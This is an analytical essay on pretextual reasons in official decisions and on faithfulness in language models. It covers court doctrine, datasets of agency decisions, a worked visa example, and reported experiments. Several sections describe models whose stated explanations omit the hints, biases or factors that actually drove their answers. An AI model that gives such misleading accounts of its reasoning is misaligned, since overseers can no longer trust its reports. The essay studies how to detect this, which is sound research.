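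American courts now look into an official's mental processes only if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he set maximum charges at stockyards, including how closely he had studied the record. The Supreme Court said this should not have happened, because judges may not be questioned in this way about their rulings and it thought administrators deserved similar respect.

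*Department of Commerce v. New York* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2019) met this condition. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said this was because the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. A majority of the Court found his choice reasonable on the evidence before him, so he would have won under the ordinary tests.

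The internal documents were evidence against the Secretary. He had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record suggested that he was then thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the Secretary had personally contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter of request, and the Justice Department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

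The Court concluded that the voting-rights rationale, the only reason the agency had stated, seemed contrived and did not explain the decision. It agreed that the decision should go back to the agency. It did not hold that the question itself was unlawful, and it did not object to officials who arrive with a policy in mind and ask lawyers to find support for it. A court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones.

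Mixed motives therefore make an agency's reasons much harder to challenge. Suppose a visa officer cares a little about an applicant's bank balance and a great deal about her nationality. If his refusal letter cites only her bank balance, that factor did play a part, so a court following this reasoning would find it hard to call the letter contrived. The applicant might have a separate discrimination claim, but she would need evidence that her nationality mattered.

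The challengers in the census case had unusually good evidence. Soon after they sued, the Secretary filed a second memo, which revealed that his department had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request. This led to the release of more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The Court said that judges rarely review so extensive a record, and rarely should. Justice Thomas, who dissented on this point, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate rationale was sincere. He feared that political opponents would now routinely accuse agencies of pretext. A visa refusal, by contrast, may have no internal correspondence behind it, and Canadian officers' working notes are deleted the same day.

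### Comparing many decisions

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, simulated a decision-maker who wants to defend every decision, however it was made. Outsiders could see the decisions and justifications, but not how the decision-maker reached them. The simulation used records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, including whether each person reoffended within two years. Zhou and Joachims set aside 4,937 cases as public reference data and used another 1,235 to test the justifications.

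A justification had to be short, relevant and checkable. It could mention features of the defendant such as the charge and the number of earlier convictions, but not race, sex or age. The limit was two features in one version of the experiment and three in another. In the reference data, people with the features it mentioned had to have reoffended significantly more, or significantly less, than arrested people in general.

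The simulated decision-maker searched every permitted combination of features and chose one that supported the outcome. In a hypothetical example, a man faces a minor charge but has several earlier convictions. If people with similar charges reoffend less than average and people with similar histories reoffend more, the decision-maker can call him low-risk by citing the charge or high-risk by citing the history. Both reasons are true, and he can verify whichever one he receives.

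Just over 68 per cent of the test cases had usable justifications for both a high and a low risk rating, so the decision-maker could defend either rating regardless of how it had reached it.

Zhou and Joachims then tried four ways of deciding. The first followed the risk ratings of COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending. The second ranked people purely by race, the third had perfect knowledge of who would reoffend, and the fourth decided at random. Even the race-based system could give an acceptable justification in 88 per cent of cases, compared with about 92 per cent for the one with perfect knowledge.

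Next, they supposed that an auditor could see all the cases. For each justification, the auditor finds everyone it could apply to and calculates what share of them got the same decision. If the decision-maker calls one man high-risk because of two earlier convictions, but rates many others with two convictions low-risk, the share is small. The table gives the average shares for justifications with up to three features, first without and then with race as a permitted feature.

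| How the system decided | Cases with a justification, race excluded | Average agreement, race excluded | Average agreement, race allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS ratings | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Race alone | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect knowledge | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| At random | 83% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who saw only the official justifications would have little evidence of bad faith. Agreement was 62 per cent for the race-based system but only 67 per cent even with perfect knowledge, because any short justification oversimplifies. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold that would separate bad faith from simplification. The clearest sign of bad faith was that agreement for the race-based system rose to 92 per cent when they allowed race as a justification. An auditor can make this comparison using only the facts and outcomes of many cases, without the decision-maker's explanations.

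A real system that gave race a small weight would produce a much smaller jump in agreement. Agreement also rose slightly for the other systems, so a modest rise would prove little. The 68 per cent figure depends on this dataset and on a statistical test that no court uses, and the simulated defendants could not argue back, so it does not estimate how many visa or benefits decisions an agency could defend either way. But a visa officer who may cite travel history, family ties, the purpose of the visit or money has a similar freedom to choose which reasons to give.

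Courts sometimes compare cases. Judges recognised the Social Security template partly because they had seen it in earlier appeals, but they were comparing wording in the small share of decisions that people had challenged. To find out whether applicants of one nationality are refused more often than others on the same facts, they would also need the approvals, which nobody appeals.

### Which texts survive

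Judges can find defects in a statement of reasons by comparing it with the law, the file and the date of the decision. They can strike down a refusal that ignores the applicant's main argument, contradicts the evidence or relies on a rule that does not exist. An unfaithful statement is likely to survive review if it gives a lawful ground that the file supports.

Review can favour officers who hide an unlawful reason over those who state it. Suppose 100 officers each unlawfully refuse a visa because of the applicant's nationality. Twenty say so, and 80 cite a low bank balance that the file confirms. If all the applicants go to court without further evidence, the court will overturn the 20 candid refusals and uphold the other 80. The prospect of review may also deter some officers from considering nationality, but nobody can tell how many from the letters that courts uphold.

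An agency that loses in court can often decide again. After the first *Chenery* ruling, the Commission "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as Murphy wrote for the Supreme Court when the case returned in 1947. This time the Court upheld the order. In Cornwall, the council informed the committee properly about the policy and gave fresh permission for the same 25 houses before the appeal was heard. Jackson dismissed the parish council's appeal, partly because quashing the old permission would have served no purpose.

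Both authorities may have sincerely reconsidered and reached the same view. The Cornwall committee, at least, had better information the second time. But an agency that only looked for a stronger argument could write an equally good second statement, and someone reading only that statement could not tell whether the agency had reconsidered.

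## What a model learns from collections of agency decisions

Training a model on official reasons has to start with the decisions agencies publish. Researchers have gathered hundreds of thousands of them into public collections, mostly for projects unrelated to whether the stated reasons were true.

### Three public collections

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) released *Pile of Law*, about 256 gigabytes of English legal and administrative text in some 10 million documents from 35 sources. They wanted to help others train legal language models and to study how governments keep private or offensive material out of public records. More than half of the text is US court opinions and filings. Agency decisions make up about 8 per cent of the release. The largest set, about 840,000 documents, comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and smaller sets cover labour disputes, immigration and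 injured federal workers.

That share grew in January 2023, when an update added letters in which US patent examiners tell applicants what is wrong with their applications. Judging by the file sizes on the Pile of Law's dataset card, these letters alone make up about 15 per cent of the enlarged collection, and agency decisions of all kinds make up roughly a fifth.

The card also shows how much each file shrinks under compression, which is a rough measure of how much wording repeats, because a compression program doesn't need to store a repeated passage in full each time. Court opinions shrink to about 21 per cent of their size, veterans' decisions to 12 per cent, and the patent letters to between 5 and 8 per cent. These figures are consistent with templated text, but they are weak evidence for it. Court filings also shrink to less than a tenth of their size, and repeated forms or duplicate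 documents would have the same effect as boilerplate reasons.

Stanford RegLab, a research group, released a second collection, which contains 324,309 decisions by the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Huang, Low and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Legal Citation Recommendation using Deep Learning*, selected them from more than a million that the Board issued between 1999 and 2017, keeping cases that raised a single issue and had complete administrative data. They were building a tool to suggest which statute or precedent a Board attorney should cite next. Their models were given a passage from a decision and trained to predict the next citation, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched the attorney's. A model can do well at this task without any information about why the veteran won or lost.

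According to Huang and colleagues, veterans appeal about 15 per cent of the Board's single-issue decisions, and a higher court reverses or sends back around 72 per cent of those. RegLab says the raw texts come with the year, topic and author of each decision. A developer who uses only this data cannot tell which reasons a court later rejected, so the model learns from all of them alike.

The third collection is more detailed. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) gathers 12,375 decisions from 2005 to 2026 by the appeals office of US Citizenship and Immigration Services. They concern people who claim extraordinary ability in their field, or who ask to immigrate without a job offer because their work serves the national interest. The office dismissed or rejected 83.8 per cent of the cases, upheld 5.4 per cent and sent 7.9 per cent back to the officers who had refused them.

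Afsharrad used AI models to break the decisions into 45,290 findings, each on a single legal criterion. The office found the criterion met in 18 per cent of these findings and not met in 56.2 per cent. In 19.8 per cent it expressly left the criterion undecided because a different issue had already settled the case, which US law allows. These undecided findings are useful for studying faithfulness because they show which grounds the office did not rely on. A dataset with only the labels "met" and "not met" would record many of them as grounds for refusal that the office never adopted.

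In this collection, the appeals office also often reached the same outcome as the original officer for partly different reasons. It fully agreed with the officer in 45.9 per cent of cases, and in another 12.6 per cent the question did not arise, for instance because the dispute was procedural. Since the office turned down 83.8 per cent of appeals, it must have turned down at least a quarter of all appeals while disagreeing with part of the officer's reasoning.

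### What the collections leave out

These collections contain the decisions but not the full files the officials saw. Each decision recounts only some of the facts, and its writer usually knows the outcome already. Someone explaining a refusal has reason to dwell on a weak bank balance and pass over a steady job. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about rules, draws on decisions by the same immigration appeals office and has a model predict the outcome from the facts and the law. A language model separated the facts from the outcome, and people checked the result. This keeps the outcome out of the facts the model is given, but those facts still omit anything the official never mentioned.

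The collections also lack officials' private notes, which American agencies do not publish alongside their decisions.

Privacy rules also remove information from the public record. Henderson and colleagues explain that US agencies keep immigration applications and Social Security disability cases out of public view and release veterans' cases without names. In *ImmigrationReason*, the agency has blacked out names, employers and other personal details, which Afsharrad notes rules out demographic analysis of individuals. If an official reacted to a detail in the file that the agency later blacked out, a model trained on the published text has no direct access to that detail.

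Many decisions never enter a collection. *ImmigrationReason* covers only refusals that somebody contested, so it has no approvals by the original officers. Researchers can use it to study which appeals succeed, but not whether officers refused one group of petitioners more often than another with similar evidence.

An agency can also stop publishing its decisions. Legal Aid Society's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks a court to order the immigration agency to publish the appeal decisions it has issued since March 2025 and to resume publishing new ones. Afsharrad's collection runs to March 2026, so at least some later decisions became available. Still, a model trained on such a collection learns from the decisions the agency chose to post.

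### The outcome comes before the reasons

Recent decisions by the immigration appeals office follow a fixed order: an introduction that announces the outcome, a section on the law, an analysis of the evidence, and a closing order. Afsharrad warns that anyone testing whether a model can predict outcomes should delete the announcement first, because otherwise the model can copy the answer from the introduction.

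Putting the result before the reasons also affects training. A model trained on one of these decisions has to predict "dismissed" before it has seen most of the evidence, and because the office turns down more than four appeals in five, "dismissed" is a good guess whatever the evidence. The model then learns to produce an analysis that fits a result already given. A developer could partly fix this by placing a summary of the evidence at the start, but the reasons would still come after the result.

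Researchers call this arrangement predict-then-explain, as opposed to explain-then-predict. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that only reasoning that comes before an answer can help cause it, but that an explanation written afterwards may still describe the decision accurately.

Reversing the order of verdict and justification might not help much. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports a test in which three models judged whether factual claims were true and justified their verdicts, in both orders. The order changed each model's accuracy by less than three percentage points. One of the models, LLaDA, fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, it settled on the verdict in the first few rounds and filled in the reasons afterwards.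 The paper attributes this to how easy it is to choose between two verdicts, so a harder case might lead to more deliberation.

Agencies seldom explain approvals at length, so once a model trained on their decisions begins a paragraph about insufficient funds, it has in effect already refused the application, even if the word "refused" comes later.

### What training rewards

Let *x* be the file, *d* the decision, *r* the written reasons, and *z* a ground that influenced the decision but that the official did not write down. A developer trains the model on examples that contain *x*, *d* and *r*.

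When the decision comes first, the model has two things to predict. It needs the probability of each decision given the file, written p(d | x), and the probability of each possible text of reasons given the file and the decision, written p(r | x, d). For each example, the training procedure calculates a penalty:

−log p(d | x) − log p(r | x, d)

The penalty is small when the model gives a high probability to the official's decision and wording. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all examples. The formula doesn't include the unrecorded ground *z*, so a model can minimize the penalty by matching the official's decisions and wording, and writing reasons that reveal *z* would not lower it further.

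Training penalises a model for giving the real reason for a decision when the letter gives a different one. Suppose an officer refused an applicant because of her country but wrote that she lacked funds. A model that gives the sentence about funds a probability of 99 per cent receives a penalty of about 0.01. A model that gives 90 per cent to a sentence about her country and 10 per cent to the sentence about funds receives a penalty of about 2.3. Training would push the second model towards the letter's wording. If officers admitted the real reason in a fifth of such letters, a model that imitated them well would state it about a fifth of the time.

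Two models with identical probabilities also receive identical penalties, however differently they work inside. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) draws a related distinction between predicting a human decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Matching p(d | x) shows that a model can predict the decision, and matching p(r | x, d) shows that it can produce the kind of rationale people write. A model that does both may still be only what Wang calls "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator", and its success would not show that the rationale describes what produced the decision.

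Training only on letters from honest officials would keep a model from learning false explanations, but it could still misstate its own reasons, because it may decide on different grounds from the officials. Suppose an officer refuses applicants only for lack of money and always says so. If most of the applicants he refuses happen to come from two countries, a model could learn to refuse by country and still copy the sentence about money. The sentence would then misstate the model's reason, even though it was true of the officer's. Siegel and colleagues raise the same concern about models that imitate explanations written by people. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that nobody can prepare a fixed set of correct explanations in advance, because the correct explanation depends on how the particular model decides, which changes during training.

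None of this proves that a trained model will be unfaithful. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones tended to give more faithful explanations, so something in how models develop may make them more faithful. But training a model to match past decisions and letters does not in itself encourage faithfulness.

### A thousand visa files

An invented example shows how a model that imitates decisions can go badly wrong while making no mistakes by the standard of its training. A visa office has 1,000 files, one for each applicant. Half the applicants have weak funds, half have weak ties to home, and half come from a country the officer distrusts. I will call such a country "flagged", though the flag exists only in the officer's mind.

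 The three features are independent of one another, so knowing one of them tells you nothing about the others.

The officer refuses the 500 flagged applicants and approves everyone else. He never mentions the country in a letter. If the applicant's funds are weak, he cites funds, and if the funds are adequate but the ties are weak, he cites ties. If both are adequate, he writes that he is not satisfied about the "purpose of visit".

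| Funds | Ties to home | Refused applicants | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 125 | Funds |
| Weak | Adequate | 125 | Funds |
| Adequate | Weak | 125 | Ties |
| Adequate | Adequate | 125 | Purpose of visit |

A developer now trains a model on all 1,000 files, including the decisions and letters. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the officer's decision and letter in every case. It refuses the same 500 people. Its letters cite weak funds in 250 cases and weak ties in 125, and the files confirm these weaknesses. The other 125 letters use a phrase so vague that nothing in the file could contradict it, so a reviewer who checked every letter against its file would find no error.

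A counterfactual test shows that the refusals depend on the applicant's country, even when the letters cite funds. If the files of the 250 applicants whose letters cite funds are changed to show plenty of money, the model still refuses all of them, now citing ties or the purpose of the visit. Changing only the country in the original files leads the model to approve all 500 applicants it had refused.

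Comparing files also reveals the real ground for refusal, without rerunning the model. The model refused 250 of the 500 applicants with weak funds and 250 of the 500 with adequate funds. The refusal rate was also 50 per cent for both weak and adequate ties. But the model refused every applicant from a flagged country and none from unflagged countries. Of the 500 people it approved, 375 had weak funds, weak ties or both, so it could have written any of those 375 a refusal letter as accurate as the ones it sent.

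An investigator needs the approved files and the applicants' countries to make this comparison. Judging from the refusal letters alone, the office seems to refuse people mainly over money. An investigator could not use *ImmigrationReason* to compare first-level decisions in this way, because it does not include the officers' approvals.

In real files, applicants from flagged countries might tend to have less money. Refusal rates would then differ by funds even if funds played no part in the decisions, so the investigator would have to compare applicants with similar funds from different countries.

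An explanation for a refusal can be true even if an applicant who fixes the stated problem is refused again. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing. Its assets exceed the limit and it also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough to exclude it under the rules. If a model explains only that the assets are too high, it gives a true ground, but a family that brings its assets under the limit will still be refused because of the home. Arunkumar V scored 20 models' explanations of refusals that had several such grounds. Of the explanations that gave at least one ground in full, 37 per cent would have left a person who acted on them still refused.

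The two cases differ once the other obstacle is removed. If the family sells its home but keeps the assets, the rules still exclude it, so the assets mattered. If the visa applicant's country is changed, however, the model approves her despite her weak funds, which means the funds were not why it refused her.

### When the real ground is not in the file

In the example, the country was in the file, so the model could learn to act on it. An official may also act on something the model never sees, such as a confidential warning, a phone call to an employer or the applicant's manner at an interview. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, note that popular methods for training a system to imitate an expert assume the system can observe everything the expert used. They work out when imitation is still possible if this assumption fails, which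 depends on how the hidden factor is connected to what the system can observe.

Suppose instead that, in the 1,000 visa files, the officer refuses the 500 applicants about whom he has received a private warning, and that nothing in the files is related to the warnings. At best, a model can learn that officers refuse half of all applicants, whatever the file contains. If it chooses decisions at the rates it has learned, it will refuse about 500 of the next 1,000 applicants, only about 250 of whom will have warnings against them. It will still write each refused applicant a letter about funds, ties or the purpose of the visit. The model refused these applicants more or less at random, so it has no hidden ground to disclose, but the letters make the refusals look considered.

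A model that always picks the most likely decision would instead refuse every applicant if the officer had warnings about 60 per cent of them.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a related problem called self-delusion. In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records do not include what the expert was told. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there. But if the model picks box 1 at random and treats that choice as the expert's, it will predict the prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

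The model makes a mistake when it treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues show that it avoids this mistake if it treats the choice as an intervention, meaning one that carries no information about where the prize was. In their example, the predicted chance of a prize then returns to one half.

A model that writes a refusal and then the reasons for it could make the same mistake. In its training examples, the word "refused" came from officers who had grounds for it. Suppose some officers phoned an employer and then wrote that the employer could not confirm the applicant's job. A model trained on their letters might refuse a new applicant and then write the same sentence, although nobody had phoned. The letter would then be false about the applicant as well as about the decision. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem is smaller when the input contains enough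 information to reveal the hidden factor.

Files often contain clues to an officer's real ground for refusal, even when the agency has removed the ground itself. Suppose an officer refuses all 500 applicants from flagged countries and approves 500 others, and the agency blacks out the country before publication. Funds are weak in 80 per cent of the flagged files and 20 per cent of the rest. A model that cannot see the country can best match the officer's decisions by refusing the 500 applicants with weak funds, 400 of whom come from flagged countries. It then agrees with the officer in 800 of 1,000 cases. When the model cites lack of funds, its explanation is faithful, even though the officer's letters giving that reason were untrue. Yet it still refuses 80 per cent of applicants from flagged countries and 20 per cent of the rest, a disparity it learned from decisions with unfaithful explanations.

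### Showing a model past decisions

An agency's decisions can influence a model that was not trained on them. A system can search a database for past cases similar to a new one and place them in the model's input, along with the rules. Agencies and companies have a reason to want this, since it should make decisions more consistent.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how past cases affect a model's decisions. They paraphrased nine public policies, such as the refund rules of the games shop Steam and the US tax agency's rules on waiving penalties, and wrote borderline requests. They kept 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes refused. For each request, they wrote near-copies with a few details changed, half of which deserved approval under the rules and half refusal. The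 model was then shown three of these near-copies as past cases and decided the request. The researchers changed the decisions recorded on the past cases but kept the request, the rules and the facts of the past cases the same.

One customer requested a refund for a game after an update removed the feature he had bought it for. The model approved his request in none of six attempts when three past cases were marked as refused, and in six of six when the same three cases were marked as approved.

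Switching the recorded decisions from refusal to approval raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points over all 65 requests. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, shifted by 32.7 points on the same requests. On a separate set of invented policies, the shifts for three models ranged from 31 to 54 points.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new requests. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1 per cent.

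| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past facts supported approval | Past facts supported refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Refused | 5.6% | 28.7% |

When the past cases had no decisions recorded, the model approved fewer requests if those cases were strong than if they were weak. Perhaps a borderline request looks worse beside three strong ones. The effect was about as large on requests that human judges thought the model should approve as on those they thought it should refuse, so the model was not simply correcting itself.

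The past cases in these tests closely resembled the request. When Yao and colleagues instead used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching the recorded decisions moved approvals by only 9 points. The effect was also small on clear-cut requests. Past decisions will therefore probably have less influence when an agency's search finds only loosely related cases, but an agency that handles thousands of nearly identical applications may well find near-copies.

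Such a system could pass on an unrecorded ground for refusal without any training on the agency's files. If it searched the 1,000 visa files for cases similar to a new applicant's, and the applicant came from a flagged country, it might return three refusals from that country, with letters citing money and ties. For an applicant with the same bank balance and a different passport, it might return three approvals. The officer's distrust would then influence the new case through these past decisions, although neither the rules nor the old letters mention it.

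The model's stated reason may not reveal that past decisions influenced the outcome. Yao and colleagues told the model to decide by applying the written criteria and to give a one-sentence reason citing the criteria it relied on. In the game refund case, the model did mention "similar past cases" when it approved the refund. The experiment shows that past decisions strongly affected the outcome, but Yao and colleagues did not measure how often the model acknowledged them in its reasons.

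Yao and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a model decides each past case afresh from its facts and the system shows the new decision in place of the recorded one. When they falsified a random quarter of the records, the false records pushed DeepSeek's decisions in the wrong direction by about 18 points without the remedy and by less than 10 points with it. But the models that decided the cases afresh also made errors, and the remedy missed its target on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which counts those errors too.

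In the visa office, this check would catch the refusal of a flagged applicant whose funds and ties were adequate. It would probably confirm the refusal of a flagged applicant with weak funds, because the rules and the file support it. To see what was wrong with that refusal, the checker would also have to look at applicants with equally weak funds whom the officer approved.

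## Testing whether a model's stated reasons drive its decisions

An investigator who doubts the reasons in a model's refusal letter can change the case file and run the model again. Researchers have built several tests on this idea. Some add an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it, while others change the fact that the model gave as its reason and check whether the decision changes too.

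### Planting an influence

In one of the earliest of these tests, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models several multiple-choice questions with their answers, followed by a new question. They reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer always had the same letter, say B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question too, and wrote detailed reasoning for it even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, but the explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

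Chen and colleagues (2025) later added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Models usually gave the hinted answer, though they would often have chosen a different one without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness, because a short explanation might leave out the hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. Agencies face a more practical difficulty, since someone investigating a real visa file has to find out which of its many details matter. The experimenters already knew what to look for because they had inserted the hint themselves.

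### Comparing claimed and measured influences

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested the effect of details that were already in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time, and its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now described as a woman, in 70 per cent of runs, again without mentioning gender.

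To turn such comparisons into a score, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept in a question. The *measured effect* is how much the model's answer probabilities change when the concept changes. The *implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means they tend to cite concepts with smaller effects more often.

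One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that it could not tell, and its explanations cited what the men were doing, never their wealth. The men's tasks had a measured effect of 0.03 on its answers, compared with 0.64 for their wealth. When the researchers removed the wealth information, the model frequently picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups. A model's explanations can therefore omit the influence of safety training as well as that of prejudice.

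GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although wealth also affected its answers and only 2 per cent of its explanations mentioned wealth. It scored well because its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had the largest effect on its answers. An agency should not rely on the score alone, since a model could score well without disclosing that nationality affected its decisions.

The overall scores are imprecise. On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 (90 per cent interval 0.42 to 1.00), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62, and GPT-4o 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86). Scores on 30 medical questions were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. All three models are now old, so the method is more useful than the scores.

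Changing one concept at a time also misses grounds that are each enough for a refusal, because the others still lead to the same decision. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) therefore ran two tests in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. A factor's *necessity* score is the share of reruns in which changing it changes the decision. Its *sufficiency* score is the share in which the decision stays the same when they keep that factor but remove the other changeable information.

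Pawar and colleagues asked eight models to match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and to name the three client details, out of 18, that had most influenced each match. In about 58 per cent of responses, on either of two measures of influence, at least one unnamed detail scored higher than the weakest named one. This comparison is harsh because it sets the best of 15 unnamed details against the worst of three named ones, and each score is based on only three reruns, so an unnamed detail will sometimes score higher by chance. More reasoning helped. On the sufficiency measure, such omissions fell from 76 per cent of GPT-5.4's responses without reasoning to 40 per cent with the most reasoning.

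The result also depends on how much the replacement value differs from the original. In a second task, models rated how risky a prompt was. Changing the factor a model had ranked first altered its rating in 71 per cent of reruns when the replacement was very different, but in only 31 per cent when it was similar. Raising a visa applicant's balance by a few pounds is therefore a weak test of whether money affects the decision.

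### Swapping the legal authority

Legal explanations name a rule, and readers tend to assume the decision follows from it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They kept the facts of a case the same and changed the rule the model had to apply.

In one illustration, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. The experimenter first asks the model whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The experimenter then gives the same facts and asks about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the named article should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that reacts only to the facts might answer yes to both, even though its explanation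 discusses a different article each time.

Across four sets of legal texts, the models named the right authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of answers. This is unimpressive, because the prompt required them to name one and they usually repeated it from the question in their first sentence. Swapping the authority changed the verdicts much less consistently. In European human rights cases, swapping the article changed 31 to 59 per cent of verdicts. In US Supreme Court opinions, where the models had to say whether a case belonged to a given area of law, swapping the area changed 30 to 77 per cent. In confidentiality agreements, swapping the obligation changed 43 to 50 per cent.

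An unchanged verdict is sometimes correct. If a state violated neither article, a model should answer no both times. Sadhu and colleagues therefore drew new samples in which the correct answers differ, for example because the court found a violation of exactly one of the two articles. A model that applies the rules correctly must change its verdict every time in these samples. The table shows how often five models did so.

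| Model | Human rights, original sample | Human rights, correct answers differ | Supreme Court, original sample | Supreme Court, correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 37% | 43% | 60% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 21% | 33% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 52% | 30% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 48% | 43% | 33% |

The cleaner samples make the result easier to interpret but don't remove the gap. For the confidentiality agreements, the correct answers differed in only 12 of the 30 documents. On those 12, the rate at which models changed their answers rose for all six models tested, to between 50 and 67 per cent. Even at the best rate, a model gave the same answer in a third of the cases where the law required different ones.

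Some of these failures may be ordinary legal mistakes. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and its errors on the two questions are unrelated. It will get both right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent, so it will change its verdict in only 68 per cent. Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9 per cent of the Article 8 questions it answered in the original sample. If it were equally accurate on both articles, it should change its verdict about 80 per cent of the time, but it did so in only 48 per cent of cases. Random error therefore probably doesn't explain all of the failures.

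Verdicts can also change when the model is not responding to the authority. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the human rights question without altering its meaning, 14 to 23 per cent of verdicts changed. Replacing the article with a made-up authority changed 10 to 52 per cent. For both Qwen models, this had more effect than swapping in another real article. That comparison is hard to interpret because "no violation" may be a sensible answer about a rule that doesn't exist.

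Each result rests on about 30 cases per model, so the intervals are wide. The original human rights figure is 31.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B (95 per cent interval 13.8 to 48.3) and 58.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B (41.4 to 75.9). Most differences between models could be due to chance, but the difference between how often models name an authority and how often their decisions depend on it is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

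In a fourth task, models read an excerpt from a US court decision and chose which of five legal rulings it relied on. Sadhu and colleagues then changed only the name of the cited precedent, replacing it with "Doe v. Roe". Between 0 and 21.7 per cent of answers changed. The models may still have considered the law, because the excerpt may have contained enough information without the name. Similarly, an official who applies a rule correctly but writes down the wrong section number has still decided under that rule.

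The researchers also read the models' internal states at the end of each sentence to find out when the verdict settled. They found no model whose verdict settled before it named the authority. The method might have missed an earlier decision, though, because models usually named the authority in their first sentence and the readings began only at the end of that sentence.

An agency could adapt the swap by choosing visa applicants who satisfy exactly one of two rules, such as having enough money and being likely to leave on time. The model would decide each file under one rule and then under the other. If it refused applicants from certain countries under both rules, the rules alone could not explain its decisions.

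### Supplying the missing fact

Refusal letters often state that something is missing, such as proof of employment. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested claims of this kind by adding the missing fact and asking the model to choose again.

The models answered general-knowledge questions by choosing among short profiles of people or films. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile stating that the director died in 2010. This was untrue, but the test only required filling the gap that the model had cited. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

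As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile, and the model kept its original choice. He then added each of the two sentences to the profile of a candidate that the model had never mentioned. He also asked again without any edits to check that the model repeated its original answer.

The table compares these edits for three models, with either four or six candidates to choose from. In each pair, the first number counts the questions where only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, and the second counts those where only the second edit did. The p-value, corrected for Rastogi's 12 comparisons, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two edits were equally effective.

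| Comparison | Four candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (p = 0.02) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.15) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.24) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.02) |
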